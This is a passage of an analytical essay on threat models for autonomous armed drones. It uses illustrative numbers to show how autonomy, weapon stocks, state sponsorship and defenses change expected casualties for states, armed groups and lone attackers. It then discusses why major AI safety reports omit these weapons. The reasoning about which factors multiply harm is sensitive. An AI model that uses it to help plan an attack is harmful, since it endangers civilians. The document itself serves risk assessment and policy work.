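Autonomy changes the first three terms but not the fourth, because a warhead does the same damage whether a person or software aims it. In the second row, twice as many drones arrive because jamming no longer stops them, but poor recognition more than cancels the gain, and the team does less harm than it did with pilots. In the last row, the drones are just as bad at recognizing people, but each member of the team launches 100 of them instead of 10, so the expected harm is four times what it was with pilots.

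With poor recognition, each autonomous drone causes 0.6 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.12 casualties on average. The team therefore has to launch 250 drones, or 25 per person, to match the 30 casualties from piloted drones. Above that number, autonomy makes the team more dangerous even if the software never improves.

Better recognition can increase casualties only up to a point, because the probability of striking a person on arrival cannot exceed 100 percent. If 100 autonomous drones struck people every time they arrived, they would cause 120 casualties, the same number as 1,000 drones with poor recognition. The number launched is limited only by money and supplies, so the number of weapons per person can matter more than how well each one recognizes its target.

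For an army trying to hit only soldiers, the third term is instead the chance of striking civilians by mistake, which better recognition lowers. The same software improvement can therefore raise the expected harm from one user and lower it from another, so a threat model has to specify what the user wants.

The model simplifies mainly by treating the four terms as independent. In practice, the number launched can change the chance of arrival. If the defenders have enough interceptors to stop 40 drones, 60 will arrive out of 100 launched, as in the table, but 960 will arrive out of 1,000. Expected casualties from the larger launch are then 192, instead of the model's 120. Launching more drones does not raise the chance of arrival against defenses that don't run out, such as a solid roof.

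Two attacks with the same expected harm can also differ greatly in how uncertain their results are and how bad the worst case is. A thousand drones running the same program may all make the same mistake, while a thousand pilots would make different ones. One decoy might fool every drone, or one error might send them all toward the same kind of civilian building.

### A state, an armed group and a lone attacker

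The table assumed that the team had as many drones as it could launch. Most attackers don't, so the first term needs its own formula:

weapons launched = the smaller of (people × weapons per person) and (armed weapons available)

The next table again uses invented numbers. Each person can launch 10 piloted drones or 100 autonomous ones in a day.

| | State | Armed group | Lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
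| People | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Armed drones available | 100,000 | 300 | 2 |
| Launched with pilots | 10,000 | 200 | 2 |
| Launched without pilots | 100,000 | 300 | 2 |
| Increase from autonomy | 10 times | 1.5 times | None |

In this example, autonomy helps the state most, because the state has more drones than its pilots can fly. Ukraine and Russia are probably in something like this position. The film instead assumes that terrorists would be the main danger. Autonomy doesn't let the lone attacker use more drones, because explosives and equipment were already the limit. Lone attackers might still benefit from greater range or from being harder to trace, but most of their constraints are unrelated to piloting.

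The armed group deserves particular attention because its position could change quickly. If a friendly government gave it 2,000 armed drones, it could launch all of them if they were autonomous, but only 200 if they needed pilots. Autonomy or outside supply alone would help such a group fairly little, but together they would multiply the number of drones it could launch by ten. Choussat considers state sponsorship one of the likelier ways for terrorists to obtain large numbers of drones and notes that Russia and China have been willing to help export their military designs to allies.

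Choussat expects rogue governments to gain more from autonomous weapons than the great powers, which already have nuclear weapons. Large swarms could let a weaker state threaten a city without using a biological weapon, which could spread out of control. Kallenborn argued in 2020 that nuclear weapons would remain the more reliable deterrent because there are many kinds of defenses against swarms. That seems right for now. Deterrence, unlike sponsoring terrorism, requires convincing an enemy that the weapon will work, and nobody has seen a mass attack by autonomous drones on a defended city.

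Choussat forecasts that sooner or later, perhaps in 5 years and perhaps in 15, anyone will be able to get hold of an inexpensive swarm with thousands of armed drones, or even millions. The argument that the parts are cheap and hard to control is strong, but the inference to universal availability is weaker, because explosives are not an ordinary consumer product and a large swarm is still expensive. At $500 each, a thousand drones would cost $500,000 before the attacker paid for warheads, storage or failures.

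### What to record besides capability

Recognition skill affects only one of the four terms directly. To estimate the others, a threat model has to include facts about the weapon, its user and the place. The next table lists seven of these facts for two weapons.

| What to record | Term it mainly affects | Antipersonnel mine | Zaporizhzhia drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Weapons per person, chance of striking people | Explodes when someone steps on it or pulls a wire | Apparently chose an aim point at a place people had picked |
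| Payload | Casualties per strike | Usually enough to kill or maim one person | Killed three and injured about eight |
| Numbers | Weapons launched | Many millions | About six in the group |
| Area and duration | Chance of striking people | One spot, for decades | Search area unknown, one flight |
| Ability to recall | Chance of striking people | None until someone clears it | Apparently none |
| Defenses | Chance of arrival | Clearance, fences and warnings | Interception, since there was no signal to jam |
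| Access to explosives | Weapons launched | Factories or improvised supplies | A state's supplies |

Function comes first because it determines how to read the other rows. The number of trained pilots limits the number of piloted drones, but autonomy mostly removes that limit and makes weapon stocks matter more.

A threat model should consider how quickly the user can get more drones, as well as how many they have now. Six drones flew toward Zaporizhzhia, but Russia has launched thousands of ordinary Molniyas. If it fitted most of them with the same computer and software as those six, the threat would grow several hundredfold without any improvement in recognition. The number of drones each operator controls is a useful warning sign because it should start rising before casualties do.

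The risk from a simple autonomous weapon depends on both the area it covers and how long it stays active. A mine has a tiny chance of striking someone on any particular day, but it stays active for thousands of days. Mobility makes the area harder to limit. Kallenborn gives the example of a gun turret on Antarctic sea ice that picks its own targets. It threatens hardly anyone while it is fixed in place, but if someone put it on wheels, it could move into a research station.

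The ability to recall a weapon mainly prevents accidents. It lets a commander call off a strike after learning that a school bus has entered the area, but it does not protect the bus from an attacker who is targeting it.

Defenses vary from place to place, so the same drone can be a minor threat to an army base and a major one to a market. Defenses also change over time, and a threat model from 2022 that relied on jamming would need revision now.

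Of these variables, governments have the most practice controlling access to explosives. Licensing and tracking explosives would not stop a state, but it could limit a lone attacker to the two drones shown in the table, regardless of how software changes.

### Why the main AI safety assessments leave these weapons out

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is the first edition of a leading international assessment of AI risk, which governments launched after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It leaves out lethal autonomous weapons because it classes them as a use of narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and because other forums cover them. The report accepts that narrow AI can be highly relevant to safety.

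*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower scope still, covering general-purpose AI and "emerging risks" at the frontier of what it can do. Its section on malicious use deals with crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, and has no chapter on autonomous weapons. The report concentrates on new abilities in the most advanced models because policymakers have the least evidence about them, and also to complement other assessments, including that of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

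Section 4.2 of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) explains that the report does not address military AI or lethal autonomous weapons because the General Assembly limited the panel to the non-military domain. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first assessment and co-chairs the second, so the omission is hardly due to either group being unaware of the other's work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 participants discussed in May, adopts the same focus on general-purpose AI and leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

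The other forum is mainly the expert group in Geneva. According to SIPRI, governments have historically discussed military AI through the subject of autonomous weapons, although they have paid more attention to other uses since 2023. The Geneva group negotiates wording for states and does not regularly estimate how many people these weapons might kill. Armed groups and lone attackers would not be parties to any agreement it reached.

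The boundary of general-purpose AI is also less clear than it seems. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because developers can adapt it to many tasks. But developers also adapt public image detectors to many tasks, such as finding weeds and tanks. Bengio and colleagues' focus on frontier AI therefore explains their exclusion of simple weapons better than generality does.

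That focus is reasonable for an assessment of the newest models, and the assessment is open about it. But a government could mistake the list of chapters for a complete list of AI's dangers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, instead sorts risks by cause, so autonomous weapons appear under misuse beside biological and cyber risks. They get about six pages, while the other two get roughly three each. The chapter calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 percent of the world's population. Even the attacks in *Slaughterbots* would probably fall short of that, so autonomous weapons did not have to threaten humanity as a whole to be included.
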